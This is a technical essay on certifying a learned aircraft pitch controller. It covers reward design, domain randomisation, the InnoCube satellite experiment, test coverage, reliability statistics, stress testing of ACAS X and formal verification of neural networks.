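According to mefby.vercel.app, the first V in EASA's draft Issue 03 covers scenarios and knowledge as well as data. The scenarios are presumably meant to play the role in reinforcement learning that data sets play in supervised learning.

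### A reward that makes the elevator oscillate

Most rewards are weighted sums of several terms, and the weights determine what the network does when the terms conflict. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) describes a typical reward for drones that race through gates. The drone earns points for getting closer to the next gate and for passing through it near the centre. Other terms cover crashes, rotation rates and commands. The points for getting closer give frequent feedback, which an untrained network needs because it rarely reaches a gate.

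For the pitch controller, the obvious reward has one term:

reward = −e²

Here e is the pitch error in degrees at each command. The formula doesn't penalize elevator movement. Suppose training produces two networks that each hold a steady pitch through light turbulence for a minute, or 3,000 commands. The first makes small corrections. The second responds to every slight error by moving the elevator as much as the actuator allows, so the elevator moves 1.2 degrees one way and 1.2 degrees back, 25 times a second. The second network corrects for gusts a little sooner and has a smaller average error.

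| | Gentle network | Oscillating network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average e² | 0.04 | 0.0225 |
| Elevator change per command | 0.1° | 1.2° |
| Score with −e² | −120 | −67.5 |
| Score with −e² − 0.05 × (elevator change)² | −121.5 | −283.5 |

With the first reward, training favors the oscillating network. The oscillation hardly affects the pitch error. If each degree of elevator accelerates the nose by 1 degree per second every second, swings this fast move the nose by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree. But on a real aircraft, the actuator would reverse 180,000 times an hour and soon wear out.

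The last row shows the correction, a penalty on the change between successive commands. Any weight above about 0.012 gives the gentle network the higher score. A weight of 10 would be too high, because the gentle network would lose more than twice as many points for its small elevator movements as for its pitch errors, and training would favour a network that kept the elevator still and let the pitch drift. The maker should choose the weight by checking trained networks against the written requirements, and record the reason for the choice. It should probably also make the last command a seventh input, since the penalty depends on it.

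### Choosing among trained networks

Training twice with the same simulator and reward can give two different controllers, because each run starts from random parameters and tries random actions. A number called the seed determines both. In a thesis on learned air combat, Greco (2026) found that as the simulation became more realistic, results became more sensitive to the starting parameters and to details of the reward, and oscillation became more common.

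Developers usually respond by training several networks and keeping the best. In *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, Neumark (2025) tested several rewards for a pitch-rate controller on a simulated Cessna Citation and compared tracking using the best network trained with each reward. Selecting the best network is sensible, but it makes the test results look better than they should.

Suppose the maker trains 20 networks, each of which would exceed the angle-of-attack limit on 2% of flights, and tests each one on 100 simulated flights. Any given network has a 13% chance of finishing with no failures, so there is a 94% chance that at least one of the 20 does. The maker picks that one and reports a perfect score. To estimate the chosen network's failure rate without bias, the maker has to test it again on flights that weren't used to choose it. The maker should also tell the authority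 how many networks it trained.

AMLAS-RL includes this second test. Developers may build several candidates, even with different rewards, and select one with the internal test plan before the verification team sees it. Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal, keep out of unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle:

| Requirement | Internal tests (1,000 runs) | Verification, random starts (500) | Verification, starts near the obstacle (250) |
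| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches the goal in at least 60% of runs | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| At most 20 time steps in unsafe zones (average measured) | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Collides in at most 10% of runs | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Starting close to the obstacle exposed a weakness that the developers' own tests had missed, and Imrie and colleagues advise revising the plans. The time spent in unsafe zones is a more convincing failure than the success rate, because 57.6% in 250 runs could easily be a chance departure from 60%. For the same reason, 60.2% in 1,000 runs barely supports a claim of at least 60%. The second requirement also sets a limit for the vehicle, but the tests measured an average, and an average of 15.9 steps is compatible with some runs lasting 40.

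### Domain randomisation

A network that passes all these tests has still only learned to fly the simulator. The most common remedy is domain randomisation, in which developers change the simulator's properties from one training flight to the next so that the network can't rely on exact values. For the pitch controller, they might randomly choose a new centre of gravity, elevator strength and sensor delay for each flight.

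*Sim to Real Transfer for Fixed Wing Uncrewed Aerial Vehicle Pitch Control* compares a baseline controller with one trained in a high-fidelity simulator and another trained with domain randomisation, using a small aircraft in a wind tunnel. The baseline suffered from the gap between simulator and aircraft, while the other two transferred successfully. The researchers then increased the aircraft's inertia, extended the elevator and offset an aileron. The controller trained in the high-fidelity simulator failed to cope with these changes, but the one trained with domain randomisation maintained its performance.

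This favours randomisation wherever the aircraft may change after training, as a cargo aircraft does with every load. But one frozen network then has to suit both the strongest and the weakest elevator in the range, so it may fly the average aircraft less well than a network trained for that aircraft alone.

### LeLaR

The fullest public account of a controller making this transfer comes from InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite developed by the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin. It reached orbit in January 2025 and turns by speeding up or slowing down three reaction wheels. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to command those wheels, and *LeLaR* describes it as the first AI-based attitude controller to succeed in orbit. An earlier European project had to limit its fully learned controller to simulation and ground tests.

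The network has three hidden layers of 64 units each, with about 11,000 parameters in total, and outputs three wheel torques once a second. Its 39 inputs include the pointing error, rotation rates, wheel speeds and magnetic field, mostly for the present and previous second, as well as its last command.

The reward gave a large bonus for pointing within about 1 degree of the target and a smaller one for getting closer. It subtracted points for turning away from the target and for rotating quickly, with an extra penalty above 10 degrees per second. Djebko and colleagues also penalised changes between successive commands, as in the elevator example, to stop the network from avoiding the rotation penalty by switching the wheels violently back and forth.

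The team trained the network entirely in simulation, in two rounds. The first produced a network that worked alongside the satellite's magnetic coils, and the team flew its wheel-control part on 30 October 2025. By then the operators had tightened the safety limits, so the team trained that part for another billion steps, or nearly 32 years of simulated flight. The simulator varied the satellite's resistance to turning by 15% on each axis. It also varied the orbit, starting rotation, sensor noise and magnetic disturbance. The team took the sensor noise from vacuum-chamber tests and scaled it up by a fifth. It had also corrected the simulator with telemetry after launch, partly because the satellite was unexpectedly magnetic.

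The satellite still differed from the simulator in ways the team hadn't modelled:

- After power-on, each wheel could ignore commands for up to about 20 seconds, and the delay varied at random.
- Near zero speed, a wheel sometimes stopped responding and then jumped.
- Measured wheel speeds could spike by more than 150 rpm while the satellite itself was unaffected.

The team left the simulator unchanged to see whether the network would still work. They ran one set of seven manoeuvres, mostly the same turn repeated, and another of six different turns. A manoeuvre counted as settled once the error on every axis had stayed below 1 degree for 15 seconds. InnoCube's conventional controller, which computes torque from the pointing error and rotation rate, performed the same two sets.

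| | Learned network | Conventional controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated turns settled | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Different turns settled | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Error limit at which every turn settled | 1° | 1.8° and 2° |

The comparison favors the network because its designers trained it to reach 1 degree, while the most demanding task in the satellite's original mission required an accuracy of only 17 degrees. An engineer tuned the conventional controller by hand for that requirement, and nobody retuned it after launch. Djebko and colleagues present the conventional controller's results as context and note that it moved the satellite more smoothly. All the pointing figures come from adding up gyroscope readings, because InnoCube has no accurate independent measure of where it points. An uncorrected drift of 0.01 degrees per second would turn the satellite by 0.6 degrees in a minute without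 appearing in the results.

For an aircraft, the settling times matter more than the final accuracy. On the six identical turns, the network took an average of 69 seconds to settle in orbit and 37 in simulation. The satellite can reach its target half a minute late without harm. A pitch controller that took nearly twice as long to reach the right angle as it did in the simulator would fail its requirements, and it might stall the aircraft in the meantime.

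The safeguards followed the ECSS machine-learning handbook. A module called the Safety Cage limited the wheels to 1,500 rpm on two axes and 700 rpm on the third, though they can reach 16,400 rpm. It would also have shut the network off if the satellite rotated faster than 20 degrees per second. Unsupervised experiments could last at most 15 minutes. None of the experiments triggered the Safety Cage, so they don't show how well an intervention works in orbit.

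The Safety Cage resembles run-time assurance, except that its backup leaves the actuators off instead of controlling the satellite. InnoCube has solar panels on every long side and can tumble safely in that state. The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) says the test showed that AI can be reliably applied in safety-critical missions. Thirteen scored manoeuvres on a satellite that could safely lose control are too little evidence for that claim, but they do show that a network of this size can handle faults it was not trained on.

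### From simulator to aircraft

Some evidence comes from fixed-wing aircraft, which are closer to the cargo aircraft. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Evolving Flight Controller for Fixed-Wing Uncrewed Aircraft*, Shukla, Benyamen and colleagues (2025) trained a network to hold cruise speed and altitude, and flight-tested it 15 times. Their simulator was a simple linear model, less detailed than engineers would normally want. A linear model is most accurate close to steady cruise, where this controller had to work, so the result doesn't suggest that the same model would be adequate for recovery from a near-stall.

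*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a policy that directly commands an interceptor's actuators. In the first flights, the team couldn't tell whether misses came from the controller or from a camera that kept losing the target. To separate the two possible causes, they replaced the target with a virtual one at a fixed point. The interceptor flew through it on five of six attempts, which showed that the controller had transferred reasonably well.

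The team also found that readings had reached the policy only 10 to 20 times a second in earlier flights, compared with 40 to 50 times a second in training. If the same happened to the pitch controller while the nose was rotating at 20 degrees per second, a reading a tenth of a second old would make the measured pitch angle wrong by 2 degrees.

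## Testing and what coverage can show

The maker of the cargo aircraft now has a frozen pitch network, a list of requirements and a simulator, and must decide which tests to run and when to stop. Under DO-178C, testers of hand-written code can stop when the tests they wrote from the requirements all pass and have exercised the code as thoroughly as its assurance level requires. Testing a trained network requires a different stopping rule.

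### Code coverage

A programmer would probably write one procedure for both hidden layers and call it twice for each elevator command:

```
for i in 1 .. 64 loop
    s := b(i) + weighted_sum(W, i, x);
    if s > 0 then
        h(i) := s;
    else
        h(i) := 0;
    end if;
end loop;
```

All 128 hidden units share the comparison `s > 0`. This decision has only one condition, so MC/DC requires only that it come out both true and false. At any moment in flight, some units will almost certainly be on and others off. The first elevator command therefore completes level A coverage of this decision after a fiftieth of a second, and would do so even if the weight tables held random numbers.

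The coverage score also depends on coding style, even among programs that compute the same elevator command. If the programmer writes out 128 comparisons, testers need enough inputs to switch every unit both on and off, but if the programmer uses the processor's built-in maximum instruction, there is no decision to cover.

Covering combinations of units would be more informative, because each pattern of on and off units gives the network a different linear formula for the elevator. In principle, 128 units can form 2¹²⁸ patterns, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, but geometry limits a network with six inputs and two layers of 64 units to at most about 7 × 10¹⁵. Visiting each of those once, at 50 commands a second, would still take more than 4 million years. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) likewise describes full MC/DC as trivial for networks with tanh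 units, which follow a smooth curve and need no comparison, but intractable for ReLU networks.

*Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) notes that gaps in coverage can reveal missing requirements in hand-written software. The network's code has no such gaps, so a score of 100% is almost no evidence of how the network flies. Testers should still measure coverage for the input manager, monitor and backup, which are ordinary software.

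### Neuron coverage

Researchers have tried measuring coverage of the network's units instead. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test pushes above a chosen threshold. This score distinguishes between sets of tests. A standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units in three networks. But a small set of tests can also score highly. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) reports an experiment in which 25 slightly altered digit images were enough to reach 100%.

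Later criteria are stricter. One splits each unit's range of values during training into sections and requires the tests to reach every section. Another requires the tests to produce values outside that range. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapted MC/DC by treating a unit as a decision and the units in the previous layer as its conditions. Testers look for pairs of inputs that show each condition changing the decision by itself. Between the pitch network's two hidden layers, that means 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs.

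Experiments mostly suggest that tests with higher coverage scores don't find more faults, so the scores may not be worth the trouble. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of many sets of tests with the faults each set revealed. One criterion, based on how surprising an input is compared with the training data, correlated positively with faults in only 3 of 30 configurations.

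*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier comparison of two ways to generate tests. Methods that try to raise coverage were less effective than gradient-based methods, which calculate how to change an input so that the network gets it wrong. However, retraining on the gradient-based tests did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven tests had uncovered. The two approaches seem to find different defects, so coverage may still be useful for generating extra tests, even if high coverage is a poor reason to stop testing.

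Much of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and a small controller might behave differently, but the probable explanation applies to both. In a hand-written autopilot, a condition called `sensor_fault` has a meaning, so a test that makes it true exercises a situation that matters. Nobody assigned a meaning to the 17th unit of the pitch network's first layer, so a test that activates it may not exercise any situation that matters. *Quantitative Projection Coverage* raises this objection and recommends covering the space of inputs instead.

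### Covering the operating conditions

EASA also expects test data to cover the whole ODD. The data should be complete, meaning that the tests reach every relevant combination of conditions, and representative, meaning that they match the expected mix of conditions.

Dividing each of the pitch network's six inputs into ten bins gives a million cells. At 1,000 short tests a second, a simulator could test each cell once in 17 minutes. But the aircraft's behaviour also depends on the centre of gravity, gusts, sensor delay, actuator wear and more. With 20 variables divided the same way, there are 10²⁰ cells, and even a billion tests a second would take almost 3,200 years.

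Ten bins may also be too few. One cell covers angles of attack from 3.4 to 5.2 degrees and pitch rates from 16 to 20 degrees per second. At the lower corner, the backup from the run-time assurance design could stop the rotation 4.6 degrees below the aircraft's 16-degree limit, but at the upper corner the aircraft would reach 17.2 degrees. A single test at the lower corner would mark the whole cell as covered.

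In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at DLR (2026) propose a way to make the number of cells manageable. They first merge related variables, such as the type and intensity of rain. They then work out how the remaining variables depend on one another and remove combinations that are physically impossible or not dangerous. Finally, they divide the rest into bins, with smaller bins where safety is more sensitive, and check whether the tests have reached every cell.

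They tried this on VerticalCAS, a simplified vertical collision-avoidance system with five variables. They didn't need to merge any variables, and they divided each one into bins of equal size.

| Step | Combinations left |
| --- | --- |
| Divide all five variables into bins | 55,296,000 |
| Use one bin each for the previous advisory and the other aircraft's vertical speed | 192,000 |
| Remove encounters that cannot become dangerous | 76,416 |

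The last step uses the aircraft's maximum climb or descent rate to limit which vertical gaps need testing. At that maximum, 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft can close about 533 feet in ten seconds. Aircraft within 100 feet of each other vertically count as in conflict, so ten seconds before the closest approach, the tests only need to cover gaps up to 633 feet. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically.

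The team then checked 1.97 million simulated states from its earlier projects. They fell into only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, an average of about 300 states per occupied cell. They covered 2,001 of the 76,416 cells that mattered, or 2.62%. The low figure is unsurprising because the team had not designed those simulations for coverage, but it shows that a large data set can leave most of an ODD untested. The program also lists the missing cells, which developers can turn into new test scenarios.

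Most of the reduction comes from giving two variables a single bin each, which narrows what is tested without proving that the other cases are safe. The DLR safety-net experiment used nine networks for the vertical system, and there are nine possible previous advisories. If each advisory has its own network, a cell could count as covered even if eight of the nine had never run there. Removing diverging encounters also hides one kind of mistake. A network that issued an advisory for a safely descending aircraft to climb back towards the traffic above it would create a conflict in a cell that did not require testing.

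Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient, because a single scenario is enough to cover a cell, whether or not it shows that the network behaved correctly.

In August, the same group addressed representativeness in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). They first choose a target distribution for each variable, preferably from real-world data, and then measure how far the test data depart from it. EASA suggests the chi-squared test, among others, but the group found it unsuitable for large data sets. With a million samples, it would firmly reject a set in which 50.2% of the flights were in the lower half of the speed range instead of the intended 50%.

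They prefer the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P ln(P/Q), where P is the intended share of each bin and Q is the actual share. Zero means a perfect match. They suggest treating values below 0.05 as excellent, 0.05 to 0.15 as good, and 0.5 or above as a failure. EASA has not adopted these engineering suggestions.

| Airspeed | Intended share | Share in the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 20% | 5% |
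| Medium | 60% | 75% |
| Fast | 20% | 20% |

The divergence here is 0.14, which counts as good, but the tests contain only a quarter of the intended slow flying, where the aircraft is closest to a stall. The maker should therefore also set a minimum for each critical bin. The method checks only one variable at a time, so a test set could match every target and still never combine slow flight with a rear centre of gravity. The maker therefore needs the completeness check too.

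### How many hours 10⁻⁹ takes

Another possible stopping rule is to test until the failure rate is demonstrably low enough. If a controller fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of surviving T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, testers need a failure-free run so long that a controller failing at that rate would have had only a 5% chance of completing it:

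e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

| Limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Ten aircraft flying nonstop | 1,000 simulators at 100 times real time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻³ (minor) | 3,000 | 12.5 days | 2 minutes |
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 3.4 years | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 342 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 34,200 years | 3.4 years |

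A test of 3 billion flight hours would take a single aircraft, flying nonstop, about 342,000 years. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts worldwide jet traffic at more than 75 million flight hours a year, so the test would take all the world's jets about 40 years.

Simulation is almost practical by comparison at 3.4 years, but the count starts again after each retraining, and a single failure raises the requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. The result also holds only for the simulator and the mix of conditions that the testers assumed. Suppose a worn actuator and a half-empty fuel tank together make the real aircraft uncontrollable once in a million hours. If the simulator doesn't model that combination, the network could complete all 3 billion hours without a failure and still have a failure rate in flight 1,000 times the limit.

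### The arguments from 1993

Two 1993 papers explained why these numbers are hard to avoid. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered the obvious shortcuts.

One approach is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improving record. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to a program from an earlier experiment, with a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. Under this model, testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. The extrapolation is even harder to justify for a neural network, because retraining can change all 4,673 parameters and introduce a fault anywhere, whereas a programmer's fix usually changes a few lines.

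Another shortcut is to let several versions of the program vote. Suppose each of three versions runs once a second and fails on one run in a million. If their failures are independent, two or more will fail together about 10⁻⁸ times an hour. Without independence, the rate could be as high as 10⁻². Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who gave 27 separately written versions of a program a million inputs each. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testers can't establish independence at very low failure rates, because observing the joint failures would take as long as testing the whole system. Three pitch networks that vote would probably have the same problem, since all three would have learned from the same simulator and reward.

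In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how much confidence in software a tester is entitled to have. In the simplest version of their model, prior evidence is treated as equivalent to b hours of failure-free running. After t real hours without a failure, the median time to the next failure is b + t hours. To reach a median of a million hours after 1,000 hours of testing, the tester therefore has to start with a belief equivalent to 999,000 failure-free hours, and the test supplies only 0.1% of the total.

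A company's good record adds only limited assurance. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous projects and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still about an 8% chance that the next product will miss its target.

A target of 10⁻⁹ gives about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which seemed reasonable to Littlewood and Strigini for one of many critical systems. But they objected that nobody could show that complex software met it. They recommended designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to meet the target, and cited British nuclear guidelines, which never assumed a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software.

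People have drawn opposite conclusions from this. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, set no numerical targets for software errors because the available methods did not give trustworthy results. Some engineers cite the 1993 arguments to support that decision. Littlewood and Strigini think assessors should instead admit that their confidence is limited before a system enters service. Their position is stronger for the pitch network, because learned flight controllers don't yet have the good service record that hand-written avionics has.

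### Prior evidence and possible perfection

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that faster computers now let engineers simulate far more testing. They point out that the main doubts then concern the test equipment and the oracle, the program that decides whether each result was correct. If the pitch controller's oracle reads the simulated angle-of-attack vane instead of the true angle, a flight that stalls with a stuck vane will count as a success.

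They also say that they never set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. If they rewrote the paper, they would mainly put more emphasis on how confident an assessor can be in a claim, given doubts about the evidence and assumptions behind it. For some systems, they see advantages in considering the probability that a program has no relevant faults. Good development practice and mathematical proof are better evidence that a program has no such faults than that it has a particular failure rate.

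This idea can help with run-time assurance. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how a suitable architecture reduces the calculation to simple arithmetic. For the pitch controller, the maker would multiply the network's rate of unsafe commands by the probability that the monitor and backup contain any fault, instead of by the share of unsafe commands they fail to handle. The maker wouldn't have to assume that the network and backup fail on different inputs, because faultless software handles every input it was designed for. But a one-in-a-million probability of any fault is a very strong claim about a program, and even a faultless program can fail if a sensor gives it bad data.

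*Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) presents a probabilistic method for deciding whether to approve a learned controller after a limited number of simulated landings. It offers no worst-case guarantee and does not try to reproduce the dynamics of a certified aircraft, so it seems more useful for choosing which controllers to test further than for certifying them.

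### Making rare failures common

Most hours of ordinary flight are uneventful, so testers can save time by simulating the dangerous moments more often. Suppose the pitch controller meets a gust close to its 10-knot limit, while flying slowly with a rear centre of gravity, once in 1,000 hours. If it gets through 3 million simulated encounters without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than one in a million such encounters. The rate of failures from this cause is then below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. At ten seconds each, the encounters take about 8,300 simulated hours, instead of the 3 billion needed if testers simulated ordinary flight.

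Importance sampling is a more general form of this method. Testers sample dangerous conditions more often than they occur in real flying, then weight each result by how much more or less likely its conditions are in real flying than in the test. The weights correct the average, provided the testers know the real probabilities. If gust encounters happen once in 100 hours rather than once in 1,000, the upper limit testers can claim for the failure rate is ten times higher. Testers also learn nothing from the 3 million encounters about failures in calm air at high speed.

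Choosing the distribution is also difficult. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) tests the method on a simulated quadrotor with 12 variables. From a million samples, importance sampling gave an upper limit of 1.38% on the failure probability, compared with 1.43% from ordinary sampling. The true value was about 1.37%. The gain was small, but failures were not rare in this example, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform at failure probabilities near 10⁻⁹.

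### How engineers tested ACAS X

ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system for which researchers have tried neural compression, shows what these methods can do in a real approval. According to Katz and colleagues, engineers used nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States to build statistical models of how aircraft behave near one another. They used the models to generate many encounters and counted the near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

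The largest comparison used 75 million simulated encounters. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 3.6 in 10,000 with ACAS X and 4.4 in 10,000 with the older system, TCAS. The statistical error was small because the simulations produced about 27,000 near-collisions with ACAS X. They produced so many because the engineers started from encounters instead of ordinary flight hours. Development also included 279 scripted encounters between real aircraft, partly to check the simulations.

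Random encounters give a good estimate of the average, but they are an inefficient way to find unusual failures. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues searched directly for such failures in prototypes of ACAS X. Their method uses reinforcement learning to control the random events in a simulation, here the pilots' manoeuvres. The search algorithm gets a higher score for bringing the aircraft closer together and for using more likely manoeuvres. If likelihood didn't count, it would mostly find pilots flying straight at each other. The algorithm doesn't need access to the simulator's internal workings, because it only chooses the seeds for the random number generators.

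The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. In one type of near-collision, two aircraft crossed altitudes during the five seconds a pilot took to respond, so the pilot began an advised climb from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received the same climb instruction. The developers recognised this as a known weakness of coordinating aircraft in pairs.

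The team started from encounters that were likely to go wrong and then steered them towards a collision, so the 18% is not a failure rate. The search may also have missed failures in encounters where it found none. The simulator modelled perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay. Lee and colleagues consider several of the failures very unlikely in real operations.

To test the pitch controller, the search could choose the gust for each second of a simulated flight. It might find that four moderate gusts, timed to match the aircraft's natural pitching motion, bring the aircraft closer to a stall than a single strong one. Lee and colleagues also describe a version that looks for cases where a new system fails and an older one doesn't. This would be especially useful after retraining, which can introduce a new weakness even when average performance improves.

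### A proposal for statistical certificates

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose making statistical tests part of the formal approval of AI systems. An authority would first publish an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must tolerate. A developer would then use two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to show that the system meets that limit.

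RoMA works on classifiers:

1. It takes one input and adds many small random disturbances, such as glare on a camera image.
2. For each disturbed input, it records how much confidence the network gives to the most likely wrong answer.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, and tries to transform them if they don't.
4. It uses the fitted curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would exceed a chosen confidence.

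gRoMA repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and uses a theorem called Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error of the average. On small collision-avoidance networks, RoMA's estimates differed from exact counts by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, whereas the exact method needed hours.

Levy and Perl suggest a limit of 10⁻⁹ in their case study of a car's emergency braking system, but they report no measured result. gRoMA would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples to bring Hoeffding's margin of error down to 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, which would take 73 years at a billion samples a second. RoMA can estimate small probabilities from far fewer samples, but only by extrapolating from a fitted curve. On a normal curve, 10⁻⁹ is about six standard deviations from the average, while 1,000 samples rarely include anything much beyond three, so checking that the samples look normal doesn't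 show that the curve is accurate at six. Levy and Perl also warn that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

The pitch network outputs one number instead of confidence scores, so someone would also have to redefine what RoMA measures. Setting the failure limit and the conditions before the test is still a good idea whatever tool the maker uses, because it prevents anyone from adjusting them to fit the results.

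### A test plan for the pitch controller

Run-time assurance makes the statistical part of the plan much easier. The design needs a network that issues at most one unsafe command per 1,000 hours, and the level A monitor and backup deal with those commands. The maker should expect a few unsafe commands in testing, so a plan that allows none could easily reject an acceptable network. The maker could instead run 30,000 simulated hours, which takes 18 minutes on 1,000 simulators, and accept the network if it issues no more than 20 unsafe commands. Passing this test would support the required rate with 95% confidence. A network with half the permitted rate would pass about nine times in ten.

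Testers also need to check whether their tests can catch a bad network. They can do this by running the tests on networks with deliberate faults, such as one trained with the wrong sensor delay. If a faulty network passes, the tests or the oracle needs improvement. Changing a few weights at random is less useful, because some changes hardly affect the elevator command.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Sign of a weak plan |
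| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements | Tests for every requirement, including the slowest speeds and the rear centre of gravity | Most tests are in steady cruise |
| ODD coverage | Smaller cells near the stall, and a reason for every combination left out | A high percentage with no list of exclusions |
| Random flights | Number of hours and pass mark fixed in advance | Testers stop when the results look good |
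| Search for failures | Adaptive stress testing with a stated computing budget | "No failures found", with no record of the search |
| Test equipment | An oracle that uses the simulator's true values, checked with faulty networks | No test has ever failed |
| Code coverage | MC/DC for the conventional software | The maker presents MC/DC as evidence about the network |
| Version tested | The frozen network, including tests on the aircraft's own computer | Results from an earlier network |

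If a network fails some test flights and its maker adds them to the training data, the next network will probably pass them, but they will no longer be an independent test. The testers should keep those flights to check that the old problem hasn't returned, and generate new ones to estimate the new network's failure rate.

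## Proving properties and carrying them into flight code

Even a billion tests miss the inputs between them. Formal verification covers those too by treating the network as a formula and reasoning about whole ranges of inputs at once. Current tools can probably check many properties of a network as small as the pitch controller in seconds. But such a proof covers only a single output of an idealised network, and the maker of the cargo aircraft needs assurance about a whole flight controlled by code on a particular computer.

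### Proving a limit by hand

A property consists of a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. For the pitch network, the region might be every state with an angle of attack above 12 degrees and the nose rising faster than 5 degrees per second, and the forbidden outputs might be all commands that push the nose up further. A verifier either finds a counterexample, which is an input in the region that produces a forbidden output, or proves that none exists.

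The method is easiest to follow on a network with one input and two hidden units:

```
h1 = max(0, x + 2)
h2 = max(0, x - 2)
y  = h1 - h2 - 2
```

This network limits values in the same way as the clamp in the limited-authority design. It outputs x unchanged between −2 and 2, −2 for anything lower, and 2 for anything higher. Suppose x can range from −5 to 5 and outputs above 2 are forbidden.

The quickest approach is to carry ranges through the network. Since x + 2 lies between −3 and 7, h1 lies between 0 and 7. Likewise, h2 lies between 0 and 3. These ranges give an upper bound on y of 7 − 0 − 2 = 5, which doesn't rule out a forbidden output. The bound is loose because h1 reaches 7 only when x is 5, while h2 is 0 only when x is 2 or less.

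Bounds that depend on x are tighter. For x between −5 and 5, h1 never rises above the line 0.7x + 3.5, and h2 never falls below the line 0.7(x − 2). Substituting these lines into the formula for y cancels x and gives y ≤ 2.9. Researchers call this linear bound propagation. Any slope from 0 to 1 is valid for the lower line, and the best tools search for the slope that gives the tightest bound.

To get from 2.9 down to 2, the verifier splits the problem according to whether h2 is on or off:

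- If x is at most 2, h2 is 0 and h1 is at most 4, so y is at most 2.
- If x is at least 2, both units are on, so y = (x + 2) − (x − 2) − 2 = 2.

The two cases cover every x, so the property holds for all infinitely many inputs. One split was enough here, but a network with n units can need up to 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every such problem. Practical tools depend on bounds that settle most units without a split.

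### The ACAS Xu networks

The verification algorithm Reluplex had its first serious trial on ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. ACAS Xu advises an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that it is clear of conflict. The original lookup table needed more than 2 GB. Researchers replaced it with 45 neural networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together the networks need less than 3 MB. Each has five inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds) and 300 hidden units. It scores the five possible advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

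Earlier work on certifying the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argued that these could not rule out faults in a network with continuous inputs. Their algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities. It gives every unit trial values, then repairs those that break a bound or disagree with max(0, ·), one at a time. It splits a unit into cases only after repairing that unit five times. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough for the bounds to determine which case applied to the rest.

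The team checked ten properties, including these:

| Situation | Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distant, much slower intruder | The score for "clear" stays below a set value | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar | "Clear" is never the worst-ranked advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead (two properties) | The advisory is never "clear" | 42 for each | All proved | 11 hours |
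| Large vertical separation | The advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left" | The advisory is "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

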